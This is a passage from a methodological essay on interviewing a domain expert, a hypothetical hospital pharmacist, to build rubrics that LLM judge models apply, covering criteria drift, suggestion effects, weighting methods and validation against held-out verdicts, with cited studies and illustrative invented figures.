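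The effect seems to have limits. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after giving reasons. Knowledgeable people did not, and the reasons they thought of fitted the attitudes they already had. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* points out that a poster only has to please its owner, so an immediate feeling is a good guide to which one to take. But the pharmacist may have no feeling about a wrong dose until she checks the figure.

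Researchers have also had trouble replicating a related claim, that people make better complex decisions when something distracts them from thinking. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 participants that found no such advantage. In other studies of this kind, most people chose the option that their own importance ratings predicted, whether or not they had time to think. Those participants received a ready-made set of attributes, as Morris and colleagues' did, so they didn't have to find words for what they liked. We therefore expect giving reasons to distort the pharmacist's judgement most for qualities such as tone, and least for errors she can point to.

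The simplest remedy is to collect some verdicts before asking for any reasons. The interviewer could randomly split 40 pairs of outputs into two equal sets, then have a participant judge the first set without comment and explain her verdicts on the second. If brevity affects her verdicts much more in the second set, explaining them has probably changed how she judges. She could also judge a few new pairs weeks later, when any temporary change should have faded. The drawback is that reasons are most reliable right after a verdict, and the interviewer can't ask for them then in the first set.

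### Suggested criteria

An interviewer that proposes criteria can remind the pharmacist of ones she would have forgotten, but she may also accept one she doesn't use, such as "cites its sources".

Suppose that before the interview there is a 30% chance that she judges by citations. The table uses invented figures for how likely she is to agree with the suggestion and how likely she is to mention citations unprompted.

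| | Probability if she uses the criterion | Probability if she doesn't | Chance that she uses it, given this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the interviewer suggests it | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Mentions it without prompting | 40% | 2% | 90% |

Her agreement raises the chance that she judges by citations only from 30% to 40%, because she would probably have agreed even if she didn't. But if she does judge by citations, an open question alone would probably not reveal it. If she doesn't mention citations in her answer, there is still about a 21% chance that she judges by them. An interviewer therefore needs to ask both kinds of question and keep track of which one produced each answer.

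Recent tools rely heavily on suggestions. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, which helps developers write automatic checks for an AI system's outputs. GPT-4 reads the system's prompt and suggests criteria, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

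Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen. All nine had GPT-4 suggest criteria at some point, including one who had written a criterion first and two who had started by grading outputs. They typically removed some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted. The suggestions may have matched what they already wanted, or reading them may have changed what they wanted. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell which.

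Suggesting more criteria doesn't necessarily produce a better list. The same paper compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system, using 100 product descriptions that two of the researchers had graded. The automatic system produced nine checks, which caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria the researchers had chosen, caught 73%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. The comparison is somewhat biased towards EvalGen because the researchers chose the criteria and also graded the descriptions.

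*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a scoring system whose initial criteria come entirely from a model. GPT-4.1 compares pairs of records, such as student essays or descriptions of patients, and lists its reasons for each verdict. The system merges these reasons into a list of criteria. It then scores the records so that the scores contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Users can correct a score, edit the list or tell a chat assistant what to change, and the system scores the records again.

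Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. They quickly came to trust the criteria, usually checking them once near the start and rarely again. Five added one or two, including an emergency surgeon who added age because blood loss is more serious in children. Some experts tested the list by adding a criterion, and felt reassured when it applied to none of the records. But this showed only that the records lacked that feature, and the list could still have missed others.

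A good list of criteria can also be combined badly, and an expert who approves the list may not notice. On 86 descriptions of patients in a mass-casualty exercise, Attune's first scores matched clinicians' labels 60% of the time. When the researchers expressed the dataset's own scoring guidelines in terms of the criteria Attune had found, agreement rose to 86%. The list apparently covered most of what the guidelines required, but GPT-4.1's comparisons had led to a different way of weighing the criteria. Chopra and colleagues also caution that the model's reasons are rationalisations, which may not explain its own verdicts.

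Language models suggest some criteria that an expert would reject. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), dietitians, maths teachers, lay users and language models all wrote criteria for AI answers. In one nutrition task, a model wrote that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted it to avoid the term. In an algebra task, a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first one so that the student could try it. The models' criteria sound reasonable, and a judge without professional training might well accept them.

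People can also agree on the wording of a criterion and mean different things. EvalGen's participants were checking lists of names and topics that a model had extracted from tweets, and all of them had a criterion against hashtags. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant didn't want Nike on the list at all, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. Both got the same check, which looked only for the sign and so matched only one participant's judgement. The pharmacist may likewise agree when the interviewer sums up her answers as "you prefer plain language", without finding out what the interviewer means by "plain".

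Recapping the pharmacist's choices for her could have a stronger effect. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* argues that people partly infer their preferences from their past choices, even when they are misinformed about what they chose. If the interviewer tells her that she has preferred the shorter summary in most pairs so far, she may start to think of herself as someone who prefers short summaries, even if length played no part in those choices.

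She may also agree because a criterion sounds respectable. Few pharmacists would want to tell a language model, and perhaps their employer, that they don't care whether a summary cites its sources. The covered box and the bin in the poster study removed much of this pressure. A hospital could reduce it by promising that managers will see only a rubric based on many people's answers.

To limit the effect of suggestions, the interviewer can start with open questions, suggest criteria only afterwards and record who first mentioned each one. If the pharmacist accepts a suggestion, such as that summaries should cite sources, the interviewer can ask her for a summary from her pile that she would have judged differently without that criterion. It can also show her two versions of a summary that are identical except that one cites sources. If she doesn't prefer the version with citations, her agreement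 is weak evidence that citations matter to her.

A small experiment could show whether suggestions change judgements or only the criteria people state. An interviewer would suggest citations to half of a group of pharmacists, and a phone number for questions to the other half. All of them would later judge the same summaries. If each half gave more weight to the feature suggested to it, the suggestions would have changed their judgements. If the halves differed only in the criteria they listed, the suggestions would have changed only what they say. Li and colleagues' null result on influence doesn't answer this question, because it concerned only average answers.

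### Criteria that change during grading

In the EvalGen study, the practitioners worked with 100 tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known names or topics from each and describe them in a sentence. Eight participants kept this task and one switched to judging the tweets' sentiment. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks while thinking aloud.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a criterion that every extracted item should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way grading outputs changes the criteria people need to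 grade them.

They conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine volunteers who had answered a call for people interested in this problem. All nine also used GPT-4's suggestions, so some of the apparent drift may have been people correcting wording they had never really agreed with.

Szymanski and colleagues separated the stages more clearly. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services each worked on three tasks in one field. For each task, they first read only the prompt and wrote criteria, which took about 10 minutes. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three AI answers and adding or revising criteria. Five language models followed the same two steps. The table shows the average number of criteria the dietitians wrote for some themes.

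| Theme | Before seeing answers | New or revised after seeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The dietitians evidently didn't think of clarity and layout until they saw answers that handled them well or badly. One dietitian added a criterion against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The second column counts only new or revised criteria, and a dietitian who had already written that an answer should ask about the user's history didn't need to write it again. The lower numbers for follow-up questions and personalisation therefore don't show that these became less important.

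The experts, lay users and models also wrote more similar criteria after reading the answers, often about features the answers already had. One dietitian, for instance, now wanted a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or a kind of overfitting, in which people tailor their criteria to the few examples in front of them. Their study can't settle the question because every participant wrote criteria from the prompt before seeing the answers. The participants might have come up with some of the new criteria anyway if they had spent another 15 minutes thinking.

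### Discovered criteria or lowered standards

Suppose the pharmacist begins with the rule that a summary must list every serious side effect. She then grades 40 summaries from a weak model, most of which leave out one or two, and relaxes the rule to require only most of the serious side effects. Perhaps she would always have accepted a summary that omits a reaction seen in one patient in 100,000, but hadn't thought of that case when she stated the rule. If so, grading has helped her find a criterion she already held. Or perhaps she has got used to omissions and now passes summaries she would have failed at the start.

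She says the same thing in both cases, so the interviewer has to look at her verdicts. This works best if she graded some summaries by overall impression before stating any rule.

| Observation | If she discovered a criterion she already held | If she lowered her standard |
|---|---|---|
| Her verdicts from before she stated a rule | They fit "most" | They fit "every" |
| Her new verdicts on the same summaries, given without seeing the old ones | Much the same | More summaries pass |
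| Her verdicts on the weak model's summaries after she has graded a much better model's | They still pass | Some begin to fail |

The EvalGen study leaves both explanations open. The two participants with the proper-noun criterion were strict at first and then wanted to be more lenient. This looks like a lowered standard, and Shankar and colleagues describe the participants as reinterpreting criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior". But these two may have been applying a badly worded rule too literally. One of them twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. People may keep grading by a rule they have stated even when they no longer believe in it, and regrading then can't show which criterion they held at the start.

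Regrading also has to allow for ordinary inconsistency. If the pharmacist regrades all 40 summaries and changes ten verdicts, random errors should produce about as many changes from fail to pass as from pass to fail. If nine of the ten go from fail to pass, random errors are an unlikely explanation, because they would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. She has to regrade all 40 because, if she regraded only the summaries she had failed, every change would be from fail to pass, and she would seem to have lowered her standard even if she had only been inconsistent.

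Research on whether choosing something makes people like it more has faced a similar problem. A choice is evidence of what a person already preferred, so her ratings of the chosen and rejected options can seem to move apart even if her preferences haven't changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* discusses experiments that avoid this problem by having participants choose without knowing what the options are.

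Showing outputs from a different model would be a stronger test, especially with two groups of pharmacists. One would start with a weak model's summaries and the other with a strong model's, and then both would judge the same mixed set. If the group that started with the weak model passed more of that set, the earlier examples would have changed its standard. The comparison should use the pharmacists' verdicts rather than the rules they state. Pharmacists who have seen only complete summaries might still state the rule as "every serious side effect" because they have never had to consider a minor omission.

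A standard that depends on the examples can sometimes be right. Chopra and colleagues argue that scoring is inherently comparative, since how urgently a patient needs treatment depends partly on who else is waiting. One of their participants said that without a rubric it is easy to be harsh on the first couple of essays. A teacher who notices this may want to go back and raise those marks. But whether a patient summary gives a safe dose doesn't depend on how many other summaries get it wrong. If the pharmacist became more tolerant of wrong doses because the model often produced them, the rubric would allow the errors the hospital wanted her to catch.

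### Asking first or grading first

People in the EvalGen study generally favoured grading some outputs before choosing criteria. The two who did this graded five to ten outputs first, and both found it very useful. One said grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who had started with criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Grading first didn't prevent drift, since one of the two still changed criteria later, as did four of the seven who started with criteria.

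Szymanski and colleagues recommend the opposite order for experts, who would see outputs only after writing their criteria. The researchers fear that seeing outputs first would pull experts towards whatever the model happens to do. Working from the prompt alone, their dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, and wanted the answer to ask about the user's dietary history. A person who starts with outputs may never think of asking about dietary history if none of the outputs does. The researchers are less worried about lay users, who need to see an answer to say whether it is clear and usable. Both recommendations are untested, since neither study randomly assigned people to start with criteria or with outputs.

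Both papers also draw on how teachers grade. Szymanski and colleagues cite advice to write a rubric before reading students' work, while Shankar and colleagues cite research showing that instructors often revise their rubrics as they grade. A teacher can do both by writing the rubric first, keeping a copy of it, and regrading the essays already graded after each revision.

An interviewer could do the same with the pharmacist, but asking for her criteria first makes her state her standards before she has judged anything. Her verdicts could then rely more on whatever is easy to put into words, as happened when people gave reasons in the poster study. Her professional knowledge should reduce this risk but not remove it. If the hospital can interview several pharmacists, half could state their criteria first and half could grade first. Comparing their verdicts on the same summaries would show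 whether the order matters for this task.

With only one pharmacist, the order of questions and grading should depend on the rubric's purpose. To predict her verdicts, the interviewer should start with silent grading. To record the standard she thinks a summary ought to meet, it should ask her before showing any summaries, then use outputs from several models to look for gaps in her answer. Whenever she relaxes a criterion, the interviewer can ask why. "I hadn't thought about very rare reactions" suggests that the first wording was too strict, while "they all leave something out" suggests that she has adjusted to the model. She may have made up either reason afterwards, so she should also regrade some early summaries.

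## Turning answers into a rubric that a model can apply

After the interview, the hospital has a transcript of the pharmacist's answers and the summaries she judged, with her verdicts. To turn these into a rubric, another language model usually extracts her criteria, words each one as an item that a reader can check, and gives each item a weight. A judge model then scores new summaries against the items. At every step, the result can depart from what she meant.

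### From remarks to checkable items

Whoever turns a remark into a criterion has to guess how far the remark generalises. For example, the pharmacist commented that summary B never mentions the liver warning. The criterion "mentions liver reactions" would be useless for most other drugs, and "is complete" would be too vague to check. "Names every serious side effect that occurred in at least one patient in 10,000" is probably closer, but her remark alone doesn't show that. The interviewer can test the guess by showing her a summary that omits a much rarer reaction.

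A model may also add criteria of its own. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) checked for this when a model converted existing rubrics into checklists, and found few or no items without support in the source. A transcript is harder to convert than an existing rubric, which is already a set of scoring rules. Linking items to the remarks they came from at least lets the pharmacist see which items have no source.

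First drafts of a rubric tend to be generic. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from online guidance but found them too general, so they held three workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts made the wording more descriptive. When they compared the chatbot's answers with a judge model's scores, they disagreed with some scores and tried to clarify the criteria. But they made only minor edits because they could not rerun the judge to see the effect of their changes.

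Several recent benchmarks set similar rules for writing rubric items. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, asked for 2 to 10 yes/no items, each with a single requirement, written before the annotator had seen any response. *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, adds that most readers should agree on whether a response meets an item. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the judge must be able to decide whether a response meets an item from the rubric text and the response alone. An item such as "The dose is correct" breaks that rule because the judge would need the trial report to check it, so the item has to state the dose.

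These rules suit some criteria better than others. For example, the pharmacist may care whether a summary reassures a frightened patient. "Tells the patient what to do if a side effect occurs" is easy to check, but a cold and alarming summary could pass it. "Has a reassuring tone" is closer to what she meant, but the result then depends on how the judge model interprets "reassuring". Zhang and colleagues concede that yes/no items may miss differences of degree in subjective tasks such as creative writing.

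### What a weighted sum leaves out

The usual way to combine the items is the weighted sum from the simple model of judgement, with yes/no marks in place of graded scores:

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, v_k(x)$$

Here $v_k(x)$ is 1 if the judge model marks output $x$ as meeting item $k$ and 0 if not. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Many systems give every item the same weight, which can let a wrong answer outscore a right one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France wins because it has a heading and a friendly closing, each of which counts as much as being correct. Overlapping items cause a similar problem, since three versions of one requirement give it three times the weight.

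Better weights can fix both of those faults, but they can't make failure on a single item enough to reject an output. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, therefore sorts its items into tiers, with a mandatory tier for conditions that no other quality can offset. The pharmacist's item about the dose would belong in the mandatory tier.

A weighted sum also can't represent interactions, where the value of meeting one item depends on whether another is met. Suppose the pharmacist wants a summary to give the risk of a headache both with the drug and without it, because either figure alone misleads patients. Both figures together are worth 4 points to her, and one alone is worth nothing. If each figure is a separate item and their weights add up to 4, a summary that gives only one figure can still earn 2 points or more. The simplest fix is a single item that requires both figures,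 but an editor who follows the usual rule of splitting any item that contains "and" will undo it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, bundled criteria recovered part of the lost score, which is some evidence that splitting can do harm.

Even with graded scores, the sum fixes how much of a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2021), which concerns the benefits and risks of drugs, contrasts this with formulas in which that amount depends on how well an option already does. The pharmacist might accept an extra page to include one more side effect if the summary is one page long, but not if it is already five.

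Some criteria matter only in certain contexts. A summary for patients who take a drug at home should explain how to store it, but a summary about an infusion given in hospital needn't. Suppose the dose has a weight of 5, side effects 3 and storage 2. An infusion summary that gets the dose and side effects right scores 8 out of 10 if the judge marks storage as failed. An applicability term avoids the penalty:

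$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_k a_k(x)\, w_k\, v_k(x)}{\sum_k a_k(x)\, w_k}$$

where $a_k(x)$ is 1 if item $k$ applies and 0 otherwise. The summary now scores 8 out of 8. But somebody has to decide when each item applies, and the pharmacist may never have mentioned it because all the summaries in her pile were about tablets.

An interviewer can look for these problems before choosing a formula. In the interviews described in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), analysts showed stakeholders hypothetical options with different strengths and asked whether they were equally good overall. If a stakeholder won't let a strength on one objective make up for a weakness on another, a simple sum doesn't match their judgment.

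### Why importance ratings are poor weights

The obvious way to weight criteria is to ask how important each one is. In *Xpertbench* (2026), experts use their professional judgement to weight each item from 1 to 10 by importance.

Suppose the pharmacist gives accuracy 50 and brevity 20. She then compares two summaries with 20 figures each. The long one gets them all right. The short one gets one wrong, so it scores 0.95 on accuracy if accuracy is the share of correct figures.

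| Criterion | Weight | Difference in score | Contribution to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 points for the long summary |
| Brevity | 20 | 1 | 20 points for the short summary |

The short summary scores 17.5 points higher, although she called accuracy two and a half times as important as brevity. She may well agree with that result if the wrong figure is a trivial rounding error, but she certainly won't if it is the dose. Her answer of 50 doesn't show whether she would agree, because the interviewer never told her which difference in accuracy to think about. She may have imagined a summary full of errors beside a perfect one, and her pile contains no such pair.

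Swing weighting, a standard method in decision analysis, includes each criterion's range in the question. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes the procedure. The person imagines an option that is bad on every criterion and chooses which criterion to improve first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the person then scores the other improvements relative to it. The interviewer could describe a three-page summary with a wrong dose and ask the pharmacist whether she would first correct the dose or cut the text to one page. She chooses to correct the dose, which gets 100 points, and says that cutting the text is worth 40. The long, accurate summary now scores 60 points higher than the short one with the wrong dose.

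On the original scale, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1, these answers imply a weight of $100 / 0.05 = 2{,}000$ for accuracy and 40 for brevity, a ratio of 50 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. This ratio applies only to the change she considered. A rounding error that also lowers accuracy by 0.05 would need a separate question. The rubric should probably list wrong doses and rounding errors as separate items.

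The same interview can check whether each step along a scale is worth the same. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, stakeholders named the point halfway in value between two levels. If the pharmacist says that two pages is halfway in value between one and five, the second page lowers the value as much as the next three together.

Swing weighting becomes awkward when there are many criteria. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) points out that experts have to judge extreme combinations, in which all but one of the criteria are at their worst. Few pharmacists will have read a summary that is wrong, rambling, unreadable and alarming all at once. The paper's method lets an expert compare more familiar options and answer with a range, which leaves a set of possible weights. If the pharmacist says only that brevity is worth between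 30 and 60 points, the accurate summary still ranks first throughout that range, so the interviewer needn't press her for an exact number.

### How far people adjust to the range

People who answer swing questions adjust their weights to the range, but not enough. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of eliciting weights while varying how much the options differed. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports the results on an index where 1 means full adjustment to the range and 0 means none. Direct importance ratings scored 0.12 and swing weights 0.62. Trade-off weights, which come from adjusting two options until they seem equally good, scored 0.63 to 0.78. In two other studies that Monat cites, the average was 0.34.

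An index of 0.62 can still leave a serious error. Monat gives the example of a car buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The Cavalier costs $15,900 and the Accord $16,100, with the Saturn priced between them, and the Accord is better than the Cavalier in every other respect. A common procedure gives the best available car 10 and the worst 0 on each criterion, so the $200 difference in price counts for the full 10 points. A buyer who uses this procedure should put much less weight on price. The totals below use Monat's weights.

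| Adjustment to the range | Weight on price | Accord | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 1.8 |

If the weights are adjusted only partially, as Fischer found with swing weights, the Cavalier still wins narrowly. Monat chose this case to make the error visible, and accepts that underadjustment often leaves the final decision unchanged. A rubric has the same weakness if the judge model rates summaries relative to one another. If the judge is told to use the whole scale from 1 to 10, it may give a 1 to the least accurate of five summaries even when all five are excellent.

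Monat proposes keeping the importance ratings and setting the ends of each scale at what the person considers terrible and excellent in general. He argues that people already think this way and are reluctant to change their weights for each new set of options. The evidence for this remedy is mixed. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that weights based on a range people intuitively had in mind were no better than weights elicited over other ranges.

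Comparing criteria in pairs has the same problem as asking for a number, because asking whether accuracy matters more than brevity also leaves out the amounts of each. Yang and colleagues have a language model decide which of two rubric items is more important, for every pair and in both orders, and then calculate the weights whose ratios best fit those decisions. They report more accurate scores than with equal weights or weights that a model assigned directly. The calculation comes from the analytic hierarchy process, an older method of decision analysis. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that this process responds significantly less to ranges than swing or trade-off weighting does.

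Well-worded yes/no items are easier to weight because they partly state the range. "Would you rather a summary gave the right dose or fitted on one page?" is close to a swing question. An item like "Is accurate" leaves the range unclear, since a summary could fail it by one rounding error or by ten wrong doses. The pharmacist should therefore weight the items after they are worded, and reweight any item that someone later rewords.

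### Errors in the rubric and errors in applying it

When the pharmacist rejects a judge model's verdict, the rubric may be wrong or the model may have misapplied it. *RubricBench* separates these causes by changing only the rubric and keeping the same judge. It contains 1,147 pairs of AI responses, each with an existing human preference. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that easily mislead a judge, for example because the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Each judge worked without a rubric, then with one it wrote itself, then with one written by human annotators. The table shows how often its verdict matched the human preference.

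| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The models were evidently much better at applying good criteria than at coming up with them. Zhang and colleagues had picked pairs in which superficial features favor the worse response, so some judges scored below 50% without a rubric. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

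One request in the benchmark asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a response that assumes 3% and fails one that asks for the rate. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models found between 26% and 54% of the human items, and most of the items they wrote matched no human item. Unmatched items aren't necessarily bad, but the models often missed criteria the annotators considered essential.

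A rubric with only a few good items can work well. On *RubricBench*, Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two human-written items per request, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric. This is encouraging for a ten-minute interview with the pharmacist. However, the benchmark's annotators wrote their items from the request, and a senior reviewer merged two independent versions, so the result doesn't show how well a rubric from one person's interview would do.

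Models can write much better criteria if they have verdicts to learn from. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a model pairs of responses with known preferences and asked what distinguishes the better one, instead of asking what makes a good response. It kept the criteria that helped to separate the pairs, learned weights for them, and repeated the process on the pairs the system still got wrong or only narrowly right. On *RubricBench*, the same judge scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the human ones. On safety questions, however, it scored 83.8% with the learned criteria and 92.5% with the human ones.

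That result required about 36,600 preference pairs, far more than any interview could collect. The pairs also came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used for their test pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the system may still have learned conventions that the two sets share. The underlying question would still work in an interview. Asking "What tells these two apart?" should produce more useful items than asking "What makes a good summary?"

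Even with human rubrics, the best judges disagreed with about 15% of the preferences. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to pairs on which people could reasonably differ and partly to how judges apply rubric items. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that response B didn't provide it but still chose B for its better explanation. In another, the rubric required the name of a real professional quarterback. Neither response gave one, and the judge chose the response that met more of the other items. In a third, both responses met every item, so the judge made up another criterion to break the tie.

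Only the first of these is clearly the judge's mistake. Counting the items met is correct under a weighted sum with equal weights, so if the quarterback was essential, the rubric needed a veto. If the rubric has no rule for ties, the judge has to settle them. A developer can prevent some of these errors by having the judge mark each item separately and calculating the total with ordinary software.

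When the pharmacist disputes the judge's verdict, the hospital can look for the cause by asking her to mark the rubric's items herself, without seeing the judge's marks. If her marks, combined by the rubric's formula, give the verdict she wanted, the judge misread the summary or an item. If they give the verdict she rejects, the rubric lacks a criterion or weights or combines the items incorrectly. She should do this for several summaries, because any one of her verdicts may be a mistake.

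### When judges and people read the same words differently

Some errors arise because people and models interpret the same rubric item differently. EvalGen's participants also differed among themselves in how they interpreted their hashtag criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared human ratings with scores from three language models and two classifiers, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without any explanation. On all seven sets of items that used graded levels, the automated scores agreed more with one another than with the human ratings.

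On most of these sets, the three language models and one of the classifiers also gave lower ratings than people did, especially for essays by people learning English. Human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top levels, 4 and 5, while the language models and that classifier each put no more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. For instance, the top level for grammar included the label "native-like". A rater used to learners' essays might apply that label more generously than a judge that takes it literally.

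They present this only as a possible explanation, based on looking at the errors. Training may also have made the judges reluctant to give top marks. The other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, does not fit the explanation. In one set-up it read the same text and matched the human level for 51.0% of the ratings, about as often as one rater matched the others (51.4%). The essays are an unusually bad case. On four of the six sets with several raters per item, the judges agreed with the human ratings at least as well as individual raters agreed with their colleagues.

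In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, judges and experts disagreed systematically on criteria that depend on implicit cultural knowledge. The pharmacist's criterion of "plain language" could cause the same problem, because she knows which words her patients understand and a judge model has only the phrase. Rao and Callison-Burch propose adding example essays for each level and replacing vague labels with observable features, though they haven't tested either change. The hospital could add to its rubric one summary the pharmacist considers plain and one she considers slightly too technical.

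Even careful rewording of a rubric can go wrong. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking edits can shift a judge's verdicts in a consistent direction while its benchmark scores hold steady.

### What a list leaves open when criteria conflict

Many lists of criteria for AI systems have no weights. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much discretion such a list leaves to whoever applies it. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two public datasets in which people had chosen the better or safer of two AI responses. For each pair of responses and each principle, GPT-4o chose the response that followed the principle better, or neither.

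The principles can then agree on a response, conflict, or all favor neither response. If they agree, the annotator has nothing left to decide. They conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs, and any verdict on those pairs puts some principles above others. When no principle favors either response, the list gives no guidance.

To see how annotators use this discretion, Buyl and colleagues count how often an annotator sides with each of two principles across all the pairs where they conflict. If accuracy and brevity conflict in 20 of the pharmacist's pairs and she sides with accuracy in 16, the supremacy of accuracy over brevity is 0.8. The researchers then turn these shares into one priority score per principle, using the Bradley–Terry formula with two principles in place of two summaries. A supremacy of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 between the two scores. They compare two annotators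 by the share of principle pairs that the two rank in opposite order. Identical rankings give 0%, and unrelated ones would give about 50% on average.

On Anthropic's dataset of harmless and harmful responses, two reward models that the researchers trained on the human choices differed from the human ranking on 14% and 21% of principle pairs. Models that had not learned from these choices differed more, on 35% of pairs for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3. On the other dataset, the same three differed on only 16% to 25%. These models are from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But they show the risk a hospital takes if it gives a judge model the pharmacist's criteria without her priorities, since the model will still rank the summaries but by priorities that nobody chose.

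Buyl and colleagues also measure how often people choose against a consensus of the principles, which they call arbitrariness. The rate was 28.9% in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% for the general preferences in the other dataset. Calling these choices arbitrary assumes that the list of principles is complete and that GPT-4o applied each one correctly. A choice against the consensus would count as arbitrary even if the annotator had a reason that none of the 21 principles covers. GPT-4o's own rate was below 1%, as expected, since it judged both which response each principle favored and which response was better overall.

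Like importance ratings, the priority scores ignore how much was at stake, since they record only which principle won. If most of the pharmacist's 20 conflicts involve a wrong dose, accuracy will nearly always win. If next month's involve only rounding errors, brevity may win most of them, and accuracy will seem less important to her although her criteria haven't changed. The counts are therefore better for finding conflicts than for setting weights. When a conflict comes up often, the interviewer can show her an example and write her answer into the rubric. The judge model can send her the other conflicts to decide.

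## Testing stated criteria against actual judgements

A rubric may not reflect how the pharmacist actually judges outputs, even if it is clear, well weighted and easy to apply. The hospital can check this by using the rubric to predict her held-out judgements.

### Running the test

The hospital first sets aside some pairs of summaries at random. It should set aside all the pairs from a given drug trial together, because a rubric that draws on her remarks about one summary of a trial has an unfair advantage on other summaries of that trial. The interviewer then questions her about the remaining trials and writes the rubric. She judges the reserved pairs without looking at the rubric, a judge model applies the rubric to the same pairs, and the hospital counts how often the two agree. If the hospital then rewrites the rubric to fix the disagreements, the next test needs fresh pairs, because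 the old ones have shaped the new rubric.

Suppose the rubric predicts 75 of 100 verdicts. The margin of error at the 95% level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.085$$

or 8.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many verdicts. At a minute each, 400 verdicts would take her nearly seven hours, to test an interview that took ten minutes.

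The figure of 75 also needs something to compare it with. These results are invented:

| Predictor | Correct out of 100 | What comparing it with her rubric shows |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model with no rubric | 68 | Whether the interview added anything |
| Judge model with another pharmacist's rubric | 71 | Whether the rubric describes her or her profession |
| Judge model with her rubric | 75 | |
| Model fitted to 60 of her other verdicts | 77 | Whether her answers were worth as much as plain labels |

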